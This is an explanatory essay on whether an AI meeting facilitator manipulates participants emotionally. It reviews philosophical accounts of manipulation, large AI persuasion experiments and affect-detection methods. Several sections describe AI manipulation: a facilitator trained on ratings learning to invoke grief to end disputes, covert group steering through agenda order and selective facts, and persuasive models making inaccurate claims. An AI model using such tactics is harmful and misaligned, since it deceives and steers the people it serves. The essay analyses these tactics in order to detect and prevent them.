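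The argument depends on what "bypass" means. In the literal sense, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine (probably wrongly) that subliminal advertising does. Step 2 is plausible on this reading, but step 1 is false. A resident who becomes afraid after hearing about the night on the road knows that he is afraid and of what, and he can ask whether the road is really so dangerous. The literal reading also excludes obvious cases of manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, none of Irving's tactics completely shuts off Tonya's reasoning.

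On a looser reading, an influence bypasses reason if it brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. This makes step 1 easier to defend, but not step 2. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell a smoker nothing new. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do isn't obviously manipulative either, and much moral argument does this.

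Both versions of step 1 assume that emotion lies outside reason, but apt emotions challenge that assumption. If the road is dangerous, a speaker who makes the other residents afraid of it has helped them respond to a reason. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, adopts the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions make their objects conspicuous. Fear, for example, makes a person notice the tornado rather than everything else they could be noticing. A resident who had always known the distance to the hospital but never thought about it may well reason better after hearing the woman's story.

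So the argument fails as a general claim, but part of it is right, because an apt emotion can be put to bad use. Noggle gives the example of Jill, who has good reason to be anxious that her employer may lay people off. Her partner Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her anxiety fits the possible layoffs but has nothing to do with the holidays. An emotion can also fit by luck. Frightening music would make the residents as afraid of a safe road as of a dangerous one, so even if the road is dangerous, the music hasn't helped them see that.

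The argument seems right to treat emotional influence as suspect when it would work just as well if the feeling had no bearing on the decision. Sunstein (2015) reaches a compatible view in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. He grants that emotions may themselves be judgements of value, but insists that a manipulator moves people without getting them to think about the values at stake.

### What the other accounts look for

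On Noggle's account, manipulation leads people astray through their beliefs, desires or emotions, each of which has ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to what matters. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone further from these ideals. In one of his cases, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when the situation calls only for regret.

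In Noggle's version, the influencer decides what is ideal, so a man who stirs up anger that he sincerely thinks the authority deserves isn't manipulating anyone, even if he is wrong about the authority. Other philosophers use an objective standard. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's version with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality, and with showing a parallel between manipulating and lying. That parallel is attractive when the influencer is a person but awkward when it is software, which may have no view about which emotions are appropriate. Nagging is also a difficult case for the account, because it doesn't fool anyone.

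Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, focus instead on secrecy. They define online manipulation as using information technology to "covertly influence another person's decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert, in their sense, if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits AI systems rather well, since participants rarely know why a system produced the words it did.

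Some manipulation is visible to its victim. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed. Whether someone had manipulated you would then depend on how alert you were, and the politically easy remedy would be to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

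Klenk seems to be right that manipulation is often secret but doesn't have to be. Carroll and colleagues disagree, arguing that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it have been persuaded, while those who know about it but don't assent have been coerced. The daughter doesn't fit either description well. She may not think her father's fear is a good reason to stay at home, yet nothing stopped her from going.

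Sunstein calls an attempt to influence people manipulative insofar as it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". Manipulation therefore comes in degrees. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend with a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. It also leaves most hard cases to the reader's judgement, as Sunstein more or less admits. Klenk objects that people often have excellent reasons for reacting without reflection. Sunstein also offers a useful symptom of manipulation, a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards. A designer can ask whether the residents would feel betrayed if they found out why the facilitator had spoken as it did.

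Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of carelessness. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. This can happen even when good reasons exist, as when a parent knows that a child should wear a coat but uses whatever gets the coat on. Klenk accepts that much parenting and a great deal of selling are manipulative by this definition, and answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. That is consistent, but it means that calling a facilitator manipulative in Klenk's sense doesn't settle whether it did wrong.

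The last account is about pressure. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced and could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who write about such cases say pressure is only one form of manipulation. Some therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Others, such as Shlomo Cohen, have stopped looking for necessary and sufficient conditions and instead compare each case with clear examples.

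### Four things the facilitator might do

The differences between these accounts are easier to see with cases. In each of the following, the AI facilitator is running the maternity-ward meeting.

- **Naming anger.** After the woman speaks, it says, "You're angry that there was no midwife that night. Have I understood you?"
- **A warm tone to raise agreement.** Its makers have found that groups settle sooner when it sounds affectionate. As soon as a majority forms, it starts telling the residents how wonderfully they have listened to one another, and asks whether they can all get behind the proposal.
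- **Stories from one side.** It asks three opponents of closure what the ward has meant to their families. It asks the man who fears for the budget only for his figures, although he has a story too, about what happened to his family the last time the town ran out of money.
- **Stressing grief to end a dispute.** Two residents are arguing about whether the authority knew that the ward was short of midwives. The facilitator says, "This family is grieving. Do we really want to argue about who knew what?" They stop.

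| Fault | Naming anger | Warm tone to raise agreement | Stories from one side | Stressing grief to end a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason (loose reading) | No, it gives the group information | Yes | Partly, since stories inform people as well as moving them | Yes |
| Tricks people into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | No, if the label is accurate | Yes, if agreement is meant to look better founded than it is | Yes, if the facilitator knows it is leaving out relevant stories | Yes, grief pulls attention off a relevant question |
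| Secretly exploits a weakness | No | Yes, unless residents know what the tone is for | Yes, if they couldn't easily spot the pattern | Yes, if it passes for simple sympathy |
| Engages too little reflection | No | Slightly | To some degree | Yes, strongly |
| Indifferent to whether it reveals reasons | No, if it chose the words to show what the anger is about | Yes | Yes, if it chose the speakers for the result | Yes |
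| Applies pressure | No, unless the label shames her | Slightly, if dissent starts to feel rude | No | Yes |

Under every account, the appeal to grief is objectionable or nearly so. The facilitator uses it to close a question that the residents need to answer, and anyone who keeps asking will look heartless. This is a problem even though the grief is real and fits its object. The case resembles what Jack does to Jill, except that the grieving family may also want to know who knew what.

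Naming anger is acceptable under all of the accounts if the facilitator is right that the person is angry and names it for the right reason. In the mock-jury experiments, a woman lost influence when she expressed anger, even though her arguments hadn't changed. A facilitator that says "you're angry" to a woman who has been reciting staffing figures could make the group pay less attention to her. If it said so to make the others discount her, that would be manipulation under most of the accounts, even if she was angry.

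The accounts disagree about the warm tone. If the facilitator is warm to everyone all evening, probably only people with the loosest view of bypassing reason would object. If the warmth appears when a majority forms, both Susser and colleagues and Klenk have an objection. Susser and colleagues' objection would disappear if the facilitator announced at the start that it uses a friendly voice because friendly voices produce agreement. Klenk's would remain, because the tone would still not be a reason to close the ward. Klenk's verdict seems better here. If a salesman tells you that he flatters all his customers, that is useful to know, but his flattery is still no reason to buy the car.

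The one-sided stories are the most puzzling case, because nobody lies or applies pressure, and the sympathy each story produces may be entirely apt. Noggle's account treats selecting them as manipulation because it keeps people from the ideal of attending to everything relevant, and he says explicitly that intentional omission counts. Sunstein similarly suggests that labels on genetically modified food might be accurate and still fix people's attention on one feature out of many. But both accounts require the facilitator to leave things out on purpose. If the system merely tends to ask mothers for stories and men for numbers, neither account applies, even though the residents would hear the same lopsided evidence.

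### When nobody meant to manipulate

That habit could easily arise without anyone wanting it. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways an AI system can learn to manipulate against its designers' wishes. It can imitate manipulative behaviour in the human writing it learned from, or it can learn manipulation from feedback, because training a system to win people's approval gives it an incentive to win it by any available means.

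Suppose a company trains its facilitator on participants' end-of-meeting ratings, and meetings that finish in a quarrel get poor ratings. Over thousands of meetings, training will favour sentences that end quarrels, including some about grief, even though nobody at the company decided to exploit bereaved families. The same can happen without such training if the developers repeatedly try new versions and keep whichever scores best.

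Whether this is manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Among humans, manipulation may require less intent than people assume. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, and they do, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Sunstein, however, insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, since otherwise cold weather could manipulate people.

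Carroll and colleagues group the possible ingredients of a definition of manipulation under four headings: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. They stress that intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible whether or not the system has intent.

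One test they report, from the computer scientist Hal Ashton, has four conditions. The system must have had alternatives, be able to tell when the result occurs, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The facilitator that mentions grief easily meets three of these. It could have said something else, it can see in the chat that the argument has stopped, and it gets better ratings when meetings are quiet. Foresight is harder to establish, because the system's model of the world is hidden in its internal workings.

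Developers can test whether a facilitator's influence seems planned without inspecting its internals. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system's behaviour looks planned if the system changes it to maintain its influence on a person. A developer could run the facilitator in simulated meetings where talking about grief prolongs quarrels. If the facilitator stops bringing up grief and finds another way to end the quarrels, ending them was probably its goal from the start.

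Carroll and colleagues don't settle whether a definition of manipulation should include intent. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it covers accidents, such as a harmful sentence that a system tries once at random and never repeats. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a later paper that builds on their definition, describes the advantage of including intent as being able to distinguish accidents from a systematic pattern. That is a good reason to look for patterns, but not obviously a reason to include intent, because one can find a pattern by comparing many meetings without any theory of what the system intended.

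Klenk's account still requires that the influencer aim at something, even though its main ingredient is carelessness. Klenk also raises the possibility that most AI systems can't aim to reveal reasons, because they can't grasp causes, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another. They would then manipulate whenever they tried to influence anyone. This was a fair worry in 2021 but looks much weaker now that an ordinary chatbot can set out the case for and against keeping a ward. The remaining worry is that a facilitator able to explain reasons could still choose its sentences because they raise its ratings.

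The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several accounts of how machines could be manipulative, including that they manipulate only in a looser sense, and that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it. The second is more useful for facilitators because it places responsibility on people, who can be blamed and can change the system. The most obvious thing for them to change is what the facilitator is rewarded for. If a company doesn't reward its facilitator for agreement or pleasant endings, the facilitator has one less incentive to learn to use grief to manipulate people.

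### Steering a group without manipulating any member

All the accounts so far concern what one party does to one person. But a group's decision can go wrong even if nobody has manipulated any of its members.

The clearest examples of manipulation involve no feelings. The political scientist William Riker wrote about tactics such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, which he called "structuring the world so you can win". Suppose the residents have a third option, a day clinic run by midwives. Four of them prefer the ward to the clinic and the clinic to closure. Four prefer the clinic, then closure, then the ward. The last four prefer closure, then the ward, then the clinic. In head-to-head votes, the ward beats the clinic, the clinic beats closure, and closure beats the ward, each by eight to four. If the residents vote on two options and then on the winner against the third, the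 third always wins. The facilitator can therefore pick the outcome by picking the order, even though every vote is sincere and well informed.

Noggle does not call this kind of influence manipulation. He compares it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse, because it changes a person's circumstances without acting on the person directly. Perhaps the word doesn't matter much, because if they found out, the residents would be just as annoyed whatever it was called.

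Emotional emphasis can have a similar effect through a small influence on each of many people. Suppose that closing the ward needs seven of twelve votes and that each resident is as likely to vote for closure as against it. If they decide independently, closure has about a 39% chance. If the facilitator dwells a little longer on fears about the budget than on fears about the road, and this raises each resident's chance of voting for closure from 50% to 55%, the chance of closure rises to about 53%. Hardly any resident would notice such a small shift in their own thinking. Real residents also influence each other, so the true effect could be larger or smaller, but the example shows why asking people one by one whether they felt manipulated is a poor check. The problem grows if the same system runs hundreds of meetings with the same slight bias.

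Someone has to speak first and someone has to speak last, but a facilitator can avoid choosing the order for the result it produces. The need for some order doesn't put that choice beyond criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this sort of defense with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

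It is harder to tell how much a facilitator has distorted a decision when it had no such plan, because we would need to know what the group would have decided otherwise. Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a baseline for recommender systems, the software that picks what people see online. Such a system can be compared with random recommendations, chronological posts, or no platform at all, and each comparison gives a different answer. For the residents, the alternative might be a random speaking order, a human chair, or a meeting in which the loudest person talks most, and the last of these is hardly neutral. Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds, so a change from their starting views doesn't show that the facilitator distorted the decision.

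A more workable question is whether the facilitator would have done the same with the sides swapped. If the man with the budget had told the angry story and the woman had brought the figures, would it have asked him for more stories? This comparison would expose a facilitator that asks only one side for more stories, though it wouldn't show what the group would have decided without distortion, if there is such a decision.

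### Why a neutral facilitator has to meet a stricter standard

Suppose the woman's brother organizes a rally to save the ward. He invites three mothers to speak, asks nobody to speak for the budget, and ends with the family's grief. Some people would find this excessive, but few would think it seriously wrong. It is seriously wrong for the facilitator to do the same things.

Sunstein's remarks on roles explain part of the difference. Everyone knows that an advertiser wants to sell and a political campaign wants votes, so people expect some manipulation from both, within limits. Other roles have different norms. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests more generally that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it breaks the terms of the relationship between the two parties, and those terms vary from one relationship to another. The residents know what the brother wants, but they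 let the facilitator decide who speaks because they believe its only aim is a good discussion.

People discount what an advocate tells them, but they have no reason to discount a chair they believe is neutral, so an equally slanted remark from the chair probably moves them further. The facilitator's influence is also more covert, even if it speaks openly, because its claim to neutrality hides its aim. Some philosophers, such as Radim Belohrad, think manipulation consists in projecting intentions other than one's real ones. A facilitator that says it is neutral while working towards an outcome does this throughout the meeting. The brother's opponents can also hold their own rally, but nobody at the meeting has the job of answering the facilitator.

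So a neutral facilitator has a duty to avoid steering the group when it can, as well as a duty not to manipulate individuals. This rules out the one-sided stories even if they aren't manipulation. When the facilitator responds to one person's emotion, it should be ready to respond to everyone's in the same way, and for a reason that people on both sides could accept. Helping the others understand what a participant is angry about is such a reason, but getting the group to a decision by nine may not be.

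This standard allows influence, which a facilitator can't avoid. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about software that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it never changed what students believed. Students want the software to teach them maths, and residents want a facilitator to help them hear each other, but neither group has asked for help in reaching a particular answer.

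A push for agreement favours whichever option is ahead when the push begins and works against the person who still has doubts, though a designer may think agreement is a neutral goal because it favours neither the ward nor the budget. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator, for instance, produced more unanimous groups as well as more correct ones. A facilitator that uses warmth to encourage agreement when seven residents favour closure is helping those seven, whatever its designers intended.

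Sunstein concludes that a person's consent can justify manipulating them, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any trick she can think of to keep him sober, but that disclosure alone can't. Consent is harder to get from a group, because each of the twelve residents would have to agree, and those with the most to lose from a hurried consensus are the least likely to.

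## How AI changes people's views, and how much of it is emotional

A facilitator's warm tone or well-timed mention of grief matters more if such things change people's views. Several very large experiments have measured what makes AI persuasive, most of them led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI). In these experiments, AI changed opinions mainly by giving people a lot of facts. Doing so had no advantage when the aim was to get people to do something. But the AI was trying to persuade one person at a time, which a facilitator isn't supposed to do.

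### Eight ways to argue

The main comparison comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted by text with one of 19 LLMs. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and each was about one of 707 political positions, on subjects such as hospital waiting times and council tax. The researchers told the LLM to persuade the person of the position without revealing that goal. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

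The LLM also got one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest, to be as persuasive as it could, moved people's views by 8.3 points. The table compares the other seven instructions with this one. A claim here is any statement that someone could check.

| Instruction | What the LLM had to do | Effect compared with the simple instruction (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
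|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that people like the listener agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Simple | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a moving story and ask for the listener's own | −0.02 | 6.9 |
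| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views and feelings before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information strategy, which had the LLM focus on "building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals", did best. Deep canvassing did worst, almost four points behind. It paid the most attention to the listener's feelings, with instructions to make people feel heard and to validate their emotions.

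The emotional strategies still changed people's views. Deep canvassing moved people nearly seven points, 1.5 fewer than the simple instruction's 8.3. Storytelling did about as well as the simple instruction, so a facilitator that tried to persuade a group using only stories could still shift its views substantially.

The experiment may also underestimate the effect of stories. The LLM had to present each one as the experience of somebody it had recently talked to online, so it presumably made them up. The woman at the maternity-ward meeting tells a true story about herself, to neighbours who can see her and ask questions. Deep canvassing is probably also less effective in a short chat, because the LLM spends the first few messages listening.

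### Why facts worked, and what they cost

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims generally changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the AI versions they tested.

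Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, but the relationship is loose. The estimated correlation is 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, based on only eight instructions. The norms instruction is an obvious exception. In the third experiment, it produced almost as many claims as the debate instruction but was slightly less persuasive than the simple instruction, which produced about a third as many. Perhaps people care more about what a policy would do than about how many others like it.

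In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for election candidates in three countries. They too found that the chatbots relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on psychological techniques. As a more direct test, the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, and the chatbots' persuasive power fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Some of the remaining effect may have been emotional, but it could also have come from appeals to values or from having a polite conversation.

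Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims in their experiments as accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% under the information instruction and 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining everything that made it more persuasive would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

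The AI's false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. In one version, the researchers told an LLM to invent evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of trying to say so much, since an LLM that runs out of good evidence has to use worse evidence to keep making points. Checking an AI facilitator's facts would therefore make it more truthful, but probably not much less influential.

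### AI against expert persuaders

The number of facts also seems to explain why AI is now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three, the AI used the information strategy to change political opinions.

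The AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI beat them by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

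The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7.

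Limiting message length therefore looks like a useful safeguard for a facilitator, and it might also make the facilitator less distracting. But it wouldn't make the facilitator harmless, because the limited AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and shifted people's views by nearly ten points.

Asking participants whether the AI misled them is a poor safeguard. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

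The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were just as persuasive as the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so perhaps each did what they were best at. Still, the result suggests that the advantage of facts comes partly from being able to produce dozens of them on demand, which an AI facilitator can do and a human chair can't.

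These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a group that votes the same evening would vote before that happens. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults who chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get them to sign a real petition, for example to reduce child poverty or end the suffering of mother pigs. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and submitted the form. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

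In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave eight pence more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and raised signing by 19.7 points. It compared eight strategies, including these three:

- Emotional activation used vivid images and a sense of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
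- Anticipated regret asked people to imagine how they would feel later if they had done nothing.
- Information gave them new facts about the issue, as in the *Science* study.

Information was among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies had the largest effect (23.7), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through increasingly large commitments (20.6). The effects of emotional activation and anticipated regret were between 16.2 and 20.6. The overall average implies that these two and the two remaining strategies averaged about 19.

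Facts seem to lose their advantage when the outcome is an action rather than an attitude, but the results don't show that emotion is the key to getting people to act. The emotional strategies beat information by at most 4.4 points, and practical planning may have beaten both. In the first experiment, information worked about as well as the other prompts.

The researchers also found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed support for a petition and how much it increased signing. They compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But they offer a plausible explanation. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, and it increased signing mostly among people who did. Supporters may need only encouragement to sign, not more facts.

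The fourth experiment with expert persuaders tested donations. The AI described what individual gifts to Save the Children achieve, and people then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7 pence. People also rated the AI as better than the canvassers at stirring their emotions, although it had been instructed to share concrete facts. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

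If they are even roughly right, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI persuasion is emotional. The experiments varied the AI's instructions, and people can have strong feelings about a fact even when it is stated without emotional language. For example, a resident can be frightened to learn how far away the nearest hospital is.

It isn't clear whether a vote in a meeting is more like an attitude or an action. Deciding privately that the ward should stay open is an attitude, but raising a hand in front of eleven neighbours also takes some courage. A facilitator could ask the residents to agree that births should be safe, then that money is limited, then that they can all live with the closure. These requests resemble the growing commitments in the petition experiment, and the facilitator could make them without using emotional language or false claims.

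### Why a ban on emotional language isn't enough

If the facilitator's developer banned emotional language to prevent manipulation, the facilitator would be following part of the information instruction, which was the most persuasive of the eight. It could still steer the residents using statements that might all be true, by telling them in a flat voice that the larger hospital has more specialists, newer equipment and a better safety record, and mentioning the road only once.

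At 0.3 points per claim, giving seven more facts for closure than against it would move each resident about two points towards closure. This estimate is very rough because the figure comes from an AI that was trying to persuade, but even small shifts can change a close vote. If the facilitator chose the facts for their effect rather than their relevance, this would count as manipulation on Klenk's account, just as if the facilitator had used grief.

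False claims and selective use of facts need separate checks. To reduce false claims, a developer can restrict the facilitator to documents that people have already vetted. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes an AI "expert on tap" that could draw on a balanced set of trusted information and give a group the most relevant parts. This would catch many invented statistics, but the AI would still decide what is relevant, so it could still present facts selectively.

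A fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time will miss a biased selection of facts. Somebody has to look at everything the facilitator said and ask what is missing. Counting the points for each side helps, but one fact, such as the night without a midwife, may matter more than six others. It would be better to let people on each side see the facts before the meeting and add any they think the facilitator has left out.

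There is still a case for restricting emotional appeals, because they changed opinions in these experiments and worked at least as well as facts at getting people to sign. But a ban on all emotional language would also stop the facilitator from telling the group what the woman is angry about, and it would not restrict the most effective way of changing opinions.

### From a persuader to a neutral facilitator

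A facilitator will probably have less influence than these persuaders. It hasn't been told to change anyone's mind, and it speaks during only part of the meeting. If it says something one-sided, another resident can object, which nobody was there to do in the experiments.

Other differences could make the facilitator's influence stronger. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) notes that AI persuasion may have less effect in the real world, because people may not want long, demanding political conversations, but the residents have already agreed to spend an evening on one. They also trust the facilitator more than they would trust an advocate, and they may repeat its points to each other.

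Researchers can give an AI detailed instructions to stay neutral. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI guide talks with people individually before a group discussion. Its rules forbid it to argue for or against the policy under discussion, to praise or criticize a person's stance, or to try to make anyone less extreme. These instructions are nearly the opposite of a persuader's, but an AI could follow all of them and still ask questions that bring out more facts for one side.

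*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two studies with 894 adults in which groups discussed contested political motions with an AI facilitator told to stay neutral. On average, people moved towards the motions by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is almost four points out of 100, or nearly half the movement achieved by the simple instruction to persuade. But people also change their minds because of what other members say, so the facilitator may have caused all, some or none of this movement.

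Other evidence suggests that neutral facilitators do have some influence. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, a facilitator that didn't argue for any position still affected where real money went. Alsobay and colleagues concluded that their GPT-4o facilitator mainly affected what information entered the discussion, not what the group did with it. This is probably the best reason to think the persuasion results matter for facilitators, because a persuasive AI also changes opinions mostly through its choice of information.

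### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared emotional and factual steering by a group's facilitator. An experiment could do this by asking groups of six to choose which of two charities receives real money. Some members should have personal experience of the problems the charities work on, so that there is something to be emotional about. Each member would privately rate both charities before the discussion.

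The researchers would then randomly assign each group to one of five conditions:

1. no facilitator;
2. a neutral facilitator;
3. a facilitator that favours one charity by choosing which true facts to mention;
4. a facilitator that favours one charity by inviting stories and acknowledging feelings mostly on that side;
5. a facilitator that does both.

In the last three conditions, the researchers would pick the favoured charity at random, so that a charity's appeal couldn't be mistaken for the facilitator's influence. They would record each group's choice, members' private ratings immediately afterwards and a month later, and whether anyone noticed the bias. Comparing the third and fourth conditions would show whether facts or feelings steer a group more. Comparing the first two would show whether a neutral facilitator still favours one side. A sixth condition, with a neutral facilitator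 barred from using emotional language, would test the ban directly.

The experiment would have to be large, because each group makes only one choice. Suppose 55% of groups choose a charity when the facilitator favours it, and 45% choose it when the facilitator favours the other one. Researchers would need about 390 groups on each side, or roughly 4,700 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference for a single kind of bias. That is almost three times as many groups as Alsobay and colleagues had. Measuring private ratings would probably take fewer people, so a first version could rely on those. Since the biased facilitators would deceive people, the researchers should tell every group about the deception afterwards and let it choose again before any money is paid out.

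## Detecting what participants feel

A facilitator can acknowledge a feeling, or dwell on one side's feelings more than the other's, only if it has some idea who feels what. It can ask people, or use affect detection, which means guessing from how they write, speak and look. LLMs seem to be fairly good at guessing how an observer would describe an emotional message, but much worse at guessing what its writer felt. They also make more mistakes about some groups than others.

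### How detection works

The simplest detector for text is a word list. One list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, links 14,182 words to eight basic emotions, and a program can count how many words for each emotion a message contains. Counting words misreads sentences like "I'm not angry", so researchers also train classifiers. They collect messages, pay people to label the emotion in each one, and train a model to predict the labels of new messages. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) trained ten classifiers and took a majority vote. With an LLM, a developer can skip the training and ask the model what the writer feels.

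Software detects emotion in speech by measuring features such as pace, pitch and rhythm, often combined with a transcript. Companies already sell such software. Yicai's *When AI Begins to Capture Human Emotions* (2026, in Chinese) describes a trade show in July 2026 where visitors spoke into a microphone and received a "voice personality card", and one firm promoted a tutor that changes its teaching style with the learner's mood. Background noise and unusual ways of expressing oneself made the results less accurate and less stable. These were sales demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about error rates.

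Older systems for analyzing faces measure movements such as a lowered brow and match them to an emotion. Newer ones use vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take images as input.

Most of these systems learn from observers' labels, which limits what their output can show. Suppose a detector tags the woman at the maternity-ward meeting as "anger, high". The tag is fairly good evidence about her expression, since other people who heard her would probably describe it the same way. It is weaker evidence about her feeling, which she is best placed to judge. It is no evidence about whether her anger is justified, since her voice can't show what the health authority did.

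### Can anyone read a feeling from a face?

The idea that faces reveal emotions owes most to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who used facial expressions to identify six basic emotions: joy, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger and fear. If each emotion has its own expression, software should be able to tell them apart on camera.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of more than a thousand studies by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, seriously weakened the idea that faces reliably show what people feel. It makes three main objections. People don't reliably make the expected face when they have the emotion, and by Barrett's account angry people scowl less than 30% of the time. People also make the same face for other reasons, such as scowling when they concentrate or hear a bad joke. And much of the evidence for the idea came from a narrow range of cultures, so it may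 not generalize.

Other psychologists defended a weaker version of the idea. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but a pattern across millions of videos can still be a poor guide to what one resident feels when frowning at a budget table.

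Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added context to emotion recognition. A scowl means something different after an insult than during arithmetic, and a vision-language model can consider the face and the situation together. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model's estimates of how positive or negative an emotion was had a correlation of 0.58 with the reference ratings, which rose to 0.68 when the model also took account of how strongly the face stood out as a clue. A correlation of 0.68 still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

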